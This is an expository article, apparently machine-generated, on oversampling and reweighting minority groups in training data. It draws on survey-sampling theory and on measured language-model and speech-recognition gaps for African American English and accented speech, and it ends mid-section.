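# Oversampling underserved groups: what reweighting research predicts for language models and minority dialects

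## What is inverse-proportion sampling?

Inverse-proportion sampling is a way of balancing data in which some groups are much larger than others. Each example's chance of selection is inversely proportional to the size of its group, so examples from a small group are drawn as often as examples from a large one. Survey statisticians have sampled groups at unequal rates since at least the 1930s, and developers of multilingual language models use milder versions of inverse-proportion sampling to keep English from dominating the training data.

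A language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on a very large number of examples. Developers usually train one in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from scratch on a huge, general body of text. In fine-tuning, it learns further from a smaller body of text that the developer picks for a particular task, style or group of users. The question of how much each group should count arises in both stages and again when someone tests the model.

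Take a developer with 10,000 texts of about equal length. Of these, 9,000 are in the standard variety, the form of the language that schools and publishers favour, and 1,000 are in a minority dialect. Those are the two groups here, a group being any part of the data or of the user population for which someone measures performance separately. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, distinguish a group's prevalence, which is its share of the population the model should serve, from its allocation, which is its share of the dataset. The dialect's allocation is 10%. Its prevalence could be 10% as well, or it could be 20%, if dialect speakers use the model as much as anyone but publish less of the writing that ends up in training sets. (Rolf and colleagues concede that counting examples is an imperfect proxy for representation. A thousand texts by three prolific authors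 would also make 10%.)

Suppose the trained model gets 90% of questions right in the standard variety and 70% in the dialect. Average accuracy weights each group by its prevalence, so if the dialect's prevalence is 10%, the average is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 70 = 88%. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy of the group that does worst, here 70%. If dialect accuracy dropped to 60%, average accuracy would fall by only one point.

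### Equal shares and the settings around them

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are, with every text counted equally. The dialect therefore gets a tenth of the total weight. To give it half, each of its 1,000 texts must count nine times as much as each of the 9,000 standard texts. In 10,000 draws balanced between the two groups, each dialect text comes up five times on average and each standard text about 0.56 times, which is the same nine-to-one ratio.

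Using that factor of nine is a decision to value the two groups equally, whatever their numbers, not a correction for an unrepresentative dataset. Importance weighting with prevalence as the target makes that correction by multiplying each example's loss by its group's prevalence divided by its allocation. If the dialect's prevalence is 20%, the weights are 2 for a dialect text and 0.89 for a standard one, a ratio of 2.25. If its prevalence is 10%, the dataset is already representative and both weights are 1.

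More generally, each group's share can be made proportional to its size raised to a power s, where s = 0 gives equal shares. The dialect's share is then 1,000ˢ / (1,000ˢ + 9,000ˢ).

| Exponent s | Temperature T | Dialect's share | Weight of a dialect text relative to a standard text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (natural shares) | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 18% | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 25% | 3 |
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 34% | 4.7 |
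| 0 (equal shares) | infinite | 50% | 9 |
| −1 | none | 90% | 81 |

"Inverse proportion" normally means s = 0. Each text's chance of selection is inversely proportional to the size of its group, 1/1,000 against 1/9,000, so the groups get equal shares of the sample. Applying the inverse to the groups' shares instead gives s = −1 and turns the minority into the majority. The word "uniform" is also ambiguous. In *Competence-based Curriculum Learning for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021), uniform sampling means equal shares for every language pair. *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses "uniformly" to describe sampling from a combined dataset, where every text has the same chance of selection and English dominates the sample.

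Language-model developers usually express this choice as a temperature, T, shown in the temperature column. Temperature sampling raises each group's natural share to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one, so s = 1/T. Raising T moves the groups towards equal shares, while lowering it towards zero moves the largest group's share towards 100%. Because a positive T can't produce a negative exponent, this method can approach equal shares but can't give smaller groups larger shares than bigger ones.

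In practice, developers have stopped well short of sampling languages equally. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) lists temperatures of 1.43 for mBERT, 2 for XLM, and 3.33 for both XLM-R and mT5. The web corpus behind mT5 holds 70 times as much English as Chinese, and a temperature of 3.33 cut that to 3.4 times in training. When the gap between two languages is very wide, though, these settings still strongly favor the smaller one. Li and colleagues report 2,733 billion English tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same corpus and 1 billion Swahili tokens, with mT5 sampling weights of 5.67% and 0.5%. English still has eleven times Swahili's share, but each Swahili token is roughly 240 times as likely to be sampled as an English one.

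Survey statisticians use a similar exponent. In *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation*, Keto and Pahkinen (2017) describe the "power allocation" that Bankier proposed in 1988, which raises each area's total to an adjustable power and multiplies the result by a measure of the area's variability. They used a power of 0.5 to allocate a sample of 112 flats across 14 districts, from a register of Finnish flats for sale. The smallest district had 112 registered flats and the largest had 1,333. Proportional allocation, with a minimum of two, gave those districts 2 and 14 sampled flats, equal allocation gave them 8 each, and power allocation gave them 6 and 11. The small district gained partly because its flats varied unusually widely in size.

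### Four ways to change the shares

A developer who wants the dialect to make up half the training data can do this in four ways, which people often conflate.

The developer can collect 8,000 new dialect texts. This is the only option that adds information, because the model sees words, constructions and subjects that were not in the first thousand. It also costs more than the others, and Rolf and colleagues note that targeted collection can burden the people it targets with surveillance or bypass their consent.

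Drawing the existing dialect texts repeatedly, usually called upsampling or oversampling, costs almost nothing. The developer draws each of the 1,000 texts nine times for every pass through the standard ones. Half the training stream is now dialect, but it still contains only 1,000 distinct dialect texts. Some developers alter the copies, a practice called data augmentation, and anything this adds comes from the rule used to alter them.

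Weighting leaves the stream alone and multiplies the loss on each dialect text by nine. Li and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to redrawing if each training step uses the whole dataset, because doubling the loss on a text has the same effect as including it twice. In real training, each step uses a small random batch, so the two methods can differ. With batches of 20 texts drawn at natural shares, about one batch in eight contains no dialect texts, while another might contain four, each with nine times the normal weight. Redrawing puts about ten dialect texts in every batch, each with normal weight.

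Weighting and redrawing push the model in the same direction on average, but weighting is noisier. Li and colleagues measured this on a model translating English into Czech, with 56 million sentence pairs, and into Romanian, with 600,000. The variance in the size of the gradients, which determine how the model is adjusted at each training step, was 2.25 with weighting and 0.62 with redrawing. The model also learned faster with redrawing, but it overfit the small language sooner, fitting its few training texts at the expense of new ones. Given enough training steps, the two methods converged to the same loss on held-out text.

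The last option is to discard 8,000 of the standard texts and train on 1,000 texts from each variety. Training takes less compute and no text repeats, but the model loses most of what it could have learned about the standard variety, along with anything in the discarded texts that would have helped it with the dialect.

All four produce a half-and-half mixture, but the first uses 18,000 distinct texts, the second and third use 10,000, and the fourth uses 2,000. A result about one may therefore not apply to the others. In Rolf and colleagues' experiments, weighting could help when a group's allocation was small relative to its prevalence, but starting with a well-composed dataset helped more.

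### Origins in survey statistics

The idea that a sample need not mirror the population goes back to Jerzy Neyman. In stratified sampling, a surveyor divides the population into groups, or strata, and samples each one separately. The statistician Arthur Bowley had considered only samples that kept the strata in their natural proportions. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, dropped that restriction. The surveyor can take the average within each stratum, multiply it by the stratum's true size and add up the results. This estimate is right on average whatever each stratum's share of the sample, as long as every stratum is sampled.

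Neyman departed from natural shares to make the overall figure more precise, not to make the sample fairer to small strata. The best allocation for precision depends on each stratum's size and how varied it is. When a survey covers many unrelated questions, or its questions are not yet known, Neyman went back to Bowley's rule, because a wrong adjustment can do worse than proportional sampling. Others have disputed who first derived some of these results (Keto and Pahkinen cite a 1923 paper by Tschuprow for the allocation rule), but Fienberg and Tanur (1995) give Neyman's 1934 paper the pivotal role in turning the mathematics into working survey plans.

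Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, extended the approach from strata to individual units with different chances of selection. Their method weights each unit by one over its probability of being in the sample, as De Waal and Scholtus (2023) explain in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*. The estimate is unbiased as long as those probabilities are known and none is zero.

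Suppose a surveyor wants to know how many of the 10,000 texts are about sport, and reads 500 from each group. Each dialect text had a 1 in 2 chance of selection, so it gets a weight of 2, and each standard text had a 1 in 18 chance, so it gets a weight of 18. If 100 of the dialect texts and 50 of the standard ones are about sport, the raw rate is 15%, but the weighted count is 100 × 2 + 50 × 18 = 1,100 texts, or 11%. These weights favour the majority because they undo the oversampling. Inverse-proportion training uses the same arithmetic in the opposite direction, to move away from the natural shares.

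*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) extended weighting from surveys to prediction. Covariate shift occurs when some inputs are more or less common in the population than in the training data, but the right answer to each input is the same in both. Dialects can break this last condition if the same words mean different things depending on who wrote them. Shimodaira weights each training example by how common its input is in the population divided by how common it is in the training data.

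With enough data, these weights are the best choice when the model's form is too simple to capture the truth. Shimodaira finds that leaving the data unweighted is best when the form is right. Roughly, a model that can fit both groups does not have to trade one off against the other, so the weights only add noise.

For samples of moderate size, the best choice lies in between. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) explains that the full weights can be unstable, and that Shimodaira's remedy is to raise them to a power λ between 0 and 1, accepting some bias to get steadier estimates. If the target is equal shares, this gives the same exponent family as before, with each group's share proportional to its size to the power 1 − λ. A temperature of 3.33 therefore corresponds to a λ of 0.7.

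### Training and testing

In training, raising the dialect from 10% to 50% of the stream changes the model's parameters and possibly its accuracy on both groups. Adjusting the finished model's scores cannot recover the model that natural shares would have produced.

In testing, the shares affect only the measurement, not the model. A test of 1,000 texts at natural shares contains 100 in the dialect, too few for a precise score on that group, and Rolf and colleagues point out that a good aggregate score can hide gaps between groups when the test set isn't diverse enough. With 500 texts from each group, the model described earlier would score 80% instead of 88%, and the tester can recover the 88% by weighting the two groups' scores by their prevalence. The tester needs 400 more real dialect texts, because running the same 100 five times would give the same 70% with no more certainty.

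## How much worse do language models serve minority dialects?

In tests from August 2026, language models got three or four more questions per hundred wrong when the questions were in African American English than when they were in Standard American English. African American English, which many African Americans speak, has its own consistent grammar. For example, "he be walking to school" describes a habit.

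In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) gave eight models 1,200 reasoning questions, each in both varieties. The pairs come from ReDial, a test set that Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*. They hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite problems in programming, logic, maths and planning so that they sounded natural but kept every number and condition. Both versions of a question have the same correct answer. Elle ran each model twice, once letting it write out its reasoning first and once asking for only the answer.

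| Model | Standard, with reasoning (% correct) | African American English, with reasoning (% correct) | Gap (points) | Gap without reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Mini | 90.1 | 86.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Qwen-3 27B | 92.3 | 87.9 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 81.1 | 79.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3 70B | 73.7 | 69.3 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3 8B | 55.9 | 50.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
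| Gemma-3 27B | 66.7 | 65.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 63.9 | 59.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 |

A three-point gap meant about a third more wrong answers for GPT-5.5, whose error rate rose from 8.9% to 12.0% in African American English. The larger Qwen model's error rate rose by more than half. Reasoning raised every model's score in both varieties but left the average gap about the same (3.5 points with reasoning, 3.3 without). Larger models didn't reliably have smaller gaps either. The larger Llama and Gemma models did, but the larger Qwen model had a wider gap than the small one, partly because the small one scored almost six points higher on planning questions when they were in African American English.

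The measured gaps were larger in 2024. Without extra prompting to reason, the models Lin and colleagues tested averaged 59.7% on the standard questions and 52.9% on the dialect ones, and GPT-4o scored 11.6 points lower in dialect. At least some of the apparent halving of the gap since then comes from changes to the test. Elle turned the questions into multiple choice, reworded instructions and corrected mistakes. Llama-3.1 70B appears in both sets of results, and its gap without reasoning was 6.4 points on the original questions and 2.9 on the revised ones. It is hard to say how much of the change comes from the models.

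Lin and colleagues also tried telling the models to rephrase each question in the standard variety before answering. This generally raised scores in both varieties, but dialect scores with rephrasing stayed below the models' scores on standard questions without it. Rephrasing also made the models write more, which costs users more when they pay by the token, as they often do.

### Testing the possible causes

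One possible cause is the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens before the model processes it. Tokenisers give common spellings a token of their own and break up rarer ones, so "building" might be one token and "buildin'" three. Elle compared tweets in African American English with standard rewrites of them and found that the dialect needed, on average, seven more tokens per hundred words.

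To test whether this lowers accuracy, Elle made nine smaller models read every question one character at a time. The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, so the way a tokeniser splits dialect words when a model reads them can't be the main problem. But all nine models had been trained on ordinary tokens, so the experiment doesn't show whether training with a different tokeniser would have helped.

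Scarce data is a more promising explanation. A model that has seen little of a dialect should predict it less well, and all nine base models (pretrained models with no further training) did. Their loss per token was about 0.56 higher on the dialect questions, so they typically gave the correct next token a bit over half the probability they did in the standard version.

Unfamiliarity alone doesn't seem to explain the drop in accuracy, because other unfamiliar text usually does less damage. Elle corrupted the standard questions in several ways, including deleting 15% of the characters, which made the text harder to predict than the dialect. None of the corruptions lowered accuracy by more than about 1.2 points, while African American English lowered it by 3.1. Lin and colleagues added typos to the standard questions until they were as hard to predict as the dialect ones. Their two larger models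 still did worse on the dialect than on the typos, but the smallest did not.

A likely reason is that a model can usually recover the intended word from a typo, while an unfamiliar construction can lead it to the wrong meaning. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o read "you gon' write a python function", followed by the function's name, as a general remark rather than an instruction to use that name. Training on more examples of such phrasing could plausibly correct this kind of mistake.

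Elle next compared the gradients, or training adjustments, that the texts would produce. If a model learned mainly from meaning, the two versions of a question should produce similar gradients. Elle measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The two versions of a question averaged 0.35, while pairs of unrelated questions in the standard variety averaged 0.57. Deleting 15% of the characters from a standard question gave 0.36, almost the same as rewriting it in the dialect.

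Elle takes this to mean that dialect text is harder for models to learn from than unrelated standard text. More modestly, the numbers could also mean that models learn different things from dialect text, which would be a reason to add more of it. These gradients cover every word of the question, so they largely reflect how to predict its wording, and two standard questions share a style of wording even when their subjects differ. The similarity is also still positive, so a small training step on one version should usually make the other slightly easier to predict. The size of the mismatch had almost no relation to whether the models answered correctly (a correlation of −0.013), so it does little to explain the wrong answers.

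Later stages of training could add their own biases. Developers often tune a pretrained model to produce answers that a second model, called a reward model, scores highly. Elle tested ten reward models on the same questions and correct answers, with the questions in each variety. Eight gave significantly different scores depending on the variety, but neither variety consistently scored higher. On average, the standard variety scored slightly higher in programming and the dialect slightly higher in logic and planning. One developer's reward model favoured the standard variety when built on the base version of Llama 8B, but favoured the dialect when built on the version already tuned to follow instructions. It isn't clear that adding dialect text to pretraining would fix such inconsistent scoring.

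Elle trained a simple classifier to tell which variety a question was in from the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes its answer. The classifier was right at least 99% of the time under normal tokenisation and at least 86% of the time when the models read character by character, compared with 50% for guessing. The models therefore represent the two varieties differently, which could affect how much each one's share of the data matters. The classifier's accuracy isn't in itself evidence of harm, since a list of telltale words might distinguish the varieties nearly as well.

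Elle trained no language models, so none of these tests can establish at which stage of training the gap arises.

### Speech recognition

The gaps are larger in speech recognition. Researchers usually score these systems by word error rate, the number of words substituted, deleted or inserted in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues found average rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers across five prominent systems. According to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*, the systems got at least half the words wrong in over 20% of the samples from Black speakers, compared with fewer than 2% of those from white speakers. The disparity was greater for people who used more African American English. The gap between Black and white speakers was just as wide when they said identical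 phrases, which suggests that pronunciation causes more of the errors than grammar does.

*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) measured such gaps in newer systems, running 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. The speakers either learned English as a second language or have regional accents from the British Isles, so none of the sets covers African American English. For each set, the researchers compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate, so the gaps are bigger than they would be for a typical minority accent.

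Even some of the latest systems had gaps of about 10 points on scripted sentences and 20 on unscripted speech. The gap shrank significantly over the period in only two of the eight sets. In one of those, the British Isles recordings, the gap grew again with the most recent releases and ended at about 9 points, its average for the whole period.

Some accents fared worse with newer systems. Meta's MMS, a 2023 recogniser that covers more than a thousand languages, had a word error rate 65 points higher than the system before it on one set of sentences read by speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language. Error rates rose much less for standard accents. Metzger and colleagues blame the way developers test their systems. Of 61 evaluations in the developers' own technical reports, only 12 took any account of accent diversity. Developers who never test an accent can't tell when a new release handles it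 badly, however much data went into training.

*Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2025) measured how two common African American English pronunciations affect speech recognition: "-in" for "-ing", and a dropped final consonant, as when "cold" sounds like "coal". They raised the word error rate of wav2vec 2.0, an older recogniser, by roughly two to four percentage points. Adding a small language model built from transcripts of the same interviews cut mistakes on the affected words by about a third, but the two pronunciations still caused extra errors, which suggests that text in a dialect is a poor substitute for recordings of it.

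### Rare in the data, and often not genuine

Scarcity of training text may be part of the problem. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open collections of pretraining text with a classifier for African American English. In most of them, between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents were classified as being in the dialect. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages, the share was 0.0009%. Lin and colleagues estimate that around 33 million people speak the dialect, roughly a tenth of the US population.

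Filters account for some of this. The creators of C4, a widely used collection of web pages, removed every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) found that this removed 42% of documents in African American English, compared with 6.2% of documents in the English associated with white Americans. Newer filters use models instead of word lists, but 13 of the 16 that Deas and colleagues tested were still more likely to discard African American English.

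Relaxing the filters would not be enough, because much of what the classifier finds isn't ordinary African American English. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers with training in linguistics to judge documents from C4. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the documents the classifier flagged with the least confidence, but in only 23% of those it flagged with the most. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and artists' names. Of the documents that did have dialect features, the judges thought 51% were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some were corporate social media posts imitating the dialect, and many did not seem to be written by humans.

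These judgments suggest that only about one in five flagged documents is African American English written by someone who speaks it. The classifier, which was trained on tweets, may also miss genuine examples, so the dialect's true share of C4 could be higher or lower than the 0.07% both teams report. About 12% of the flagged documents in C4 overlap substantially with hip hop lyrics, which are a real use of the dialect but differ from how most people would ask a chatbot a question.

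In C4, 0.07% of documents are flagged as African American English, so inverse-proportion sampling that gave the dialect half the total weight would count each flagged document about 1,400 times as much as each unflagged one. Most of that extra weight would go to search terms, imitations and machine-written text.

Transcripts of interviews with speakers of the dialect are a better source than tweets or lyrics, and most of the filters that Deas and colleagues tested favored them. But few such transcripts are online, so the researchers suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the choice of filter.

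Generating the missing text would be cheaper than collecting it, but generated text can misrepresent the dialect. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, had three older models write tweets and invented interviews in the dialect. The models usually underused or misused its grammar, and the interviews often relied on stereotypes such as poverty, gangs and absent fathers. When Lin and colleagues instead used rules to insert dialect grammar into standard questions, scores fell less than on the human rewrites, so the rules evidently miss some of what lowers the models' scores.

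### What more data could change

The strongest argument for more data is that it would make unfamiliar wording familiar. Some evidence from Vietnamese supports this. In *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026) had people from six dialect regions rewrite 400 questions, then tested ten models on them. Scores fell by 2.8 points on average. They fell by 6.2 and 4.7 points on the two dialects that a small language model predicted least well, both from the north-central coast, and did not fall on the northern dialect, which is close to the written standard. This pattern is what one would expect if exposure helps, but six dialects are too few to settle the matter. Reviewers also thought that 6.5% of the rewrites had lost some of their meaning, which may explain part of the drop.

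Familiarity with a dialect would not necessarily change how models judge the people who use it. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that all 19 models tested, from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China, rated text in African American English as less professional than standard text, and its writers as less educated and less hireable. The difference in hireability was statistically significant for 14 of the models. These ratings look more like a bias learned in training than a failure to understand the text. More training text in the dialect could weaken or strengthen that bias, depending on what the text is like. Deas and colleagues had judges assess flagged C4 documents that passed the word filter and had dialect features. The judges thought that about a quarter of these documents reinforced stereotypes, though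 they rarely agreed on which ones.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested how six models label the sentiment of social media posts. To rule out translation errors, it counted only posts that kept the same label across two versions in African American English. Depending on the model, 13% to 48% of these posts got a different label in standard English. The models may have misread the dialect, or they may have read it correctly but associated it with hostility.

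There is also evidence that some models can already recognize the dialect's grammar fairly well. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) asked models to spot five grammatical features in 100 excerpts from recorded interviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning enabled, scored 0.91 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Yet when continuing the conversations, it used the dialect less than the speakers and the other models did. De Timmerman and colleagues want developers to change both the pretraining data and the data used for later tuning. It isn't clear that users would want the result, since Deas and colleagues cite research in which African American users preferred chatbots that reply in the standard variety.

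More dialect data looks most useful for misread phrasing and, if it comes as recordings, for unfamiliar pronunciation. It looks much less useful for erratic reward models, tests that leave out minority accents, and learned prejudice, which low-quality dialect text could make worse. Even the expected benefits are inferred from models that were already trained. Lin and colleagues wanted to test whether fine-tuning on African American English would narrow the gap on ReDial, but they couldn't gather enough text in the dialect.

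## What does statistical theory predict for each group and for the average?

Giving a minority dialect a larger share of the training data should make a model better at the dialect and worse at the standard variety. Statistical theory gives rough estimates of both effects. In the simplest model, a developer who is collecting new text can triple the share of a dialect that makes up 10% of use before average performance falls below its starting level. Raising the dialect to an equal share lowers the average, and doing so by reweighting old text also reduces precision considerably.

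The average here is the population risk. A group's risk is the model's average loss on new examples from that group, and Rolf and colleagues write the population risk as the sum of the group risks, each multiplied by the group's prevalence. For a dialect with a prevalence of 10%:

population risk = 0.1 × dialect risk + 0.9 × standard risk

A change in the dialect's risk moves this average one-ninth as much as the same change in the standard variety's risk. Oversampling the dialect therefore helps the average only if the dialect's risk falls more than nine times as much as the standard variety's rises. This condition is hard to meet, but a small group can gain much more from an extra text than a large group loses by giving one up.

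### Reweighting existing text

Ordinary training minimises a similar sum, with allocations in place of prevalences. Importance weighting can replace the allocations with any target shares by giving each text a weight equal to its group's target share divided by its allocation. If a dialect has an allocation of 10% and the developer wants it to count for half of the sum, each dialect text gets a weight of 5 and each standard text a weight of 0.56. For any fixed model, the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss in the target population, meaning that it equals that loss on average across all the datasets the developer might have drawn. Kimura and Hino give the general proof, in which the training probability in the weight's denominator cancels the probability of drawing the example.

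The proof assumes that every group appears in the data and that each group's texts are a fair sample of that group. The second assumption is a problem for web text in African American English, because much of what a classifier flags as the dialect isn't genuine. Weighting would give an unbiased estimate of the model's loss on all the flagged text, including the text that isn't genuine.

Even with good data, the weighted loss is noisier than the unweighted one. Rolf and colleagues show that each group adds to its variance the group's share of the data, times the square of its weight, times the variance of the loss within the group. Take the earlier example of 1,000 dialect texts with a weight of 5 and 9,000 standard texts with a weight of 0.56. If the loss has the same variance within both groups, set here to 1, the dialect contributes 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 and the standard variety 0.9 × 0.31 = 0.28.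 The total is 2.78, compared with 1 for unweighted data, and nine-tenths of it comes from the 1,000 dialect texts.

Statisticians often express this loss of precision as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise estimate. The formula is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so it is easiest to use 9 and 1:

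(1,000 × 9 + 9,000 × 1)² / (1,000 × 81 + 9,000 × 1) = 324,000,000 / 90,000 = 3,600

Weighting to equal shares therefore leaves the precision of 3,600 texts, which is also 10,000 divided by 2.78. Milder weights lose less precision: those that match a temperature of 2, which give the dialect a 25% share, leave the precision of 8,000 texts, and those that match a temperature of 3.33 leave the precision of about 6,100.

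The same number appears in the error of a trained model. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) analyses a simple two-class classifier in which one class is rare. When the rare class makes up 10% of the data and the weights make the two error rates equal, the paper's formula gives exactly the error of a classifier trained on a balanced sample 2.78 times smaller. Discarding common examples until the classes are equal gives the error of a balanced sample five times smaller. By this measure, 10,000 texts with this imbalance are equivalent to 3,600 balanced ones if the developer weights them and 2,000 if the developer discards the surplus. Collecting a new sample of 5,000 texts from each group would avoid this loss.

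Effective sample size describes how precisely the balanced average can be estimated from the data. The estimate of the loss on the dialect alone is still based on 1,000 texts, whatever weight each one has.

Rolf and colleagues also prove that a sample for estimating a fixed model's loss can be improved unless each text's weight is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of its group's losses. A different allocation, with more texts from the groups that had too much weight, gives the same expected result with less variance. If both groups' losses are equally variable, the best sample matches the target proportions and weights every text equally. If the dialect's losses have twice the standard deviation and the target is equal shares, the best sample has two dialect texts for every standard one, and each dialect text gets half the weight of a standard one. This is Neyman's allocation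 rule applied to losses instead of survey answers.

### The best mix to collect

Choosing an allocation for training requires some account of how a group's risk falls as data accumulates. Rolf and colleagues propose this one:

group risk = σ² / (the group's own examples)ᵖ + τ² / (all examples)^q + δ

The first term falls as the group's own data grows, at a rate set by the exponent p. The second falls as the total amount of data grows, because the model can learn things that all groups share from any group's data. The last is a floor that no amount of data removes. The constants σ² and τ² set how much the group's own data and the total data matter.

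A language model might learn arithmetic from text in any dialect but need text in African American English to learn what "he be walking" means. If σ² is zero, the model has nothing specific to a group to learn, so that group's share of the data doesn't matter. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter* (2025) reports that this sometimes happens in practice.

With a fixed total, only the first term depends on the mix. At the best mix, swapping a text from one group for a text from another can't lower the average any further, so one more text must be worth the same in every group. The value of one more text is the slope of the own-data term multiplied by prevalence, which is proportional to prevalence × σ² / shareᵖ⁺¹. Making this equal across groups gives the best allocation for average risk:

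best share ∝ (prevalence × σ²)^(1/(p+1))

Suppose σ² is the same for both groups. Because p is positive, the exponent is between 0 and 1, so it shrinks the differences between groups but never removes them.

The mix that gives the best average lies between natural and equal shares because two effects oppose each other. With p = 0.5 and natural shares, one more dialect text lowers the average three times as much as one more standard text, because the standard variety is much further into diminishing returns. At equal shares, both groups are at the same point on the same curve, but one more standard text lowers the average nine times as much as one more dialect text because it benefits nine times as many users.

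The table shows this calculation for 10,000 fresh texts, with σ² = 1 and p = 0.5 for both groups. It includes only the own-data term, the excess error that more data from the group would remove.

| Dialect's share of the data | Dialect's excess error | Standard variety's excess error | Average excess error | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (natural) | 0.0316 | 0.0105 | 0.0126 | none |
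| 19% (best for the average) | 0.0229 | 0.0111 | 0.0123 | −3% |
| 25% | 0.0200 | 0.0115 | 0.0124 | −2% |
| 31% (same average as natural) | 0.0180 | 0.0120 | 0.0126 | none |
| 50% (equal) | 0.0141 | 0.0141 | 0.0141 | +12% |

Raising the dialect's share from 10% to 19% lowers its excess error by about fifteen times as much as it raises the standard variety's. The average improves because this ratio is above nine. Raising the share from 10% to 50% gives a ratio of only about five, so the average gets worse, although the dialect's excess error still falls by 55% while the standard variety's rises by 34%.

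The average barely changes between 10% and 31%, but the dialect's excess error falls by 43% over that range. A developer who looked only at the average would have almost no reason to choose among these mixes, even though the choice would matter a lot to dialect speakers.

The 12% increase is also relative to the excess error, not to the total error. If the shared term and the floor together added 0.10 to each group's error, equal shares would raise the average from 0.1126 to 0.1141, or by 1.3%. All these figures assume that every text is new, so repeating the same 1,000 dialect texts five times would not give the results in the last row.

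Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, found a similarly flat optimum in a different model. They defined four groups by two yes-or-no attributes, calculated the best linear classifier for each of 117,649 training mixes, and then calculated its accuracy on a population with equal groups. The balanced mix scored 0.921. A tenth of the mixes scored at least 0.918, including some that were substantially unbalanced. From many lopsided starting points, moving directly toward balance was not the quickest way to improve accuracy. For a developer who has to pay for each dialect text, a nearly balanced mix may be as good as an exactly balanced one.

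### What changes the answer

The best dialect share depends on p. It is 25% at p = 1 and 12% at p = 0.1. But p is hard to determine. Rolf and colleagues fitted their model to five datasets and got exponents from about 0.02 to 0.54, often different for the two groups in the same dataset. When the exponents differ, the formula above doesn't hold exactly, and the best mix can change with the size of the dataset.

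The choice of shares matters less when the exponent p is low, because adding data does little to reduce either group's error. At p = 0.1, equal shares cut the dialect's excess error by only 15% and raise the average excess error by 3.5%.

The best share also changes if one group is harder to learn. If the dialect's σ² is twice the standard variety's, its best share rises from 19% to 27%, and even equal shares give a slightly better average than natural ones. For a 10% group with p = 0.5, the best share exceeds half only if the group's σ² is more than nine times the majority's, and falls below 10% only if it is less than a third of the majority's. Some oversampling is therefore likely to improve the average in this model, but full equality is best for the average only in special cases.

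Equal shares also don't always give equal errors. If the dialect's σ² were twice the other group's, its excess error would still be twice as high at equal shares. Equalizing the two excess errors would take a dialect share of 80% and raise the average excess error by 41% compared with natural shares. In this model, inverse-proportion sampling minimizes the worst group's error only when the groups are equally hard to learn and have the same error floor.

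With more than two groups, Rolf and colleagues prove that every group of average size or smaller should get at least its natural share, as long as σ² is equal across groups. Some larger groups can gain too. In their example of four groups with prevalences of 68%, 30%, 1% and 1%, the best shares with p = 1 are about 52%, 35%, 6% and 6%, so only the largest group's share falls.

The formula closely resembles temperature sampling, with 1/(p+1) in place of 1/T, so T = p + 1. This is a deduction, and it holds only if σ² is the same for every group and the corpus has the same group proportions as the population. An exponent of p = 0.5 then corresponds to a temperature of 1.5.

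The temperature of 1.43 used for mBERT would be best for the average if p were 0.43, which is within the range that Rolf and colleagues found. The temperature of 3.33 used for XLM-R and mT5 would require p = 2.33, far outside that range. It could still be a reasonable choice, because the developers may care about small languages for their own sake, and web text may under-represent the people who speak them. For example, if a dialect makes up 10% of the corpus but 20% of use, its best share at p = 0.5 is 28%, which requires a temperature of about 2.4.

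### When one model can't suit both groups

In the scaling model, groups compete only for places in the dataset. With unlimited data, each group's error would reach its floor and the mix would no longer matter. A single model can achieve this if it is flexible enough to learn what each group needs and can identify from the input which group it comes from. If it lacks either ability, some tradeoff between groups remains however much data the developer collects.

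The effect of adding data from one group depends heavily on whether the model can tell the groups apart. Rolf and colleagues describe two groups whose outcomes follow the same linear rule, except that one group's outcomes are higher by a constant amount. Their model knows which group each example comes from and learns a separate constant for each group, so more data from one group never has to hurt the other.

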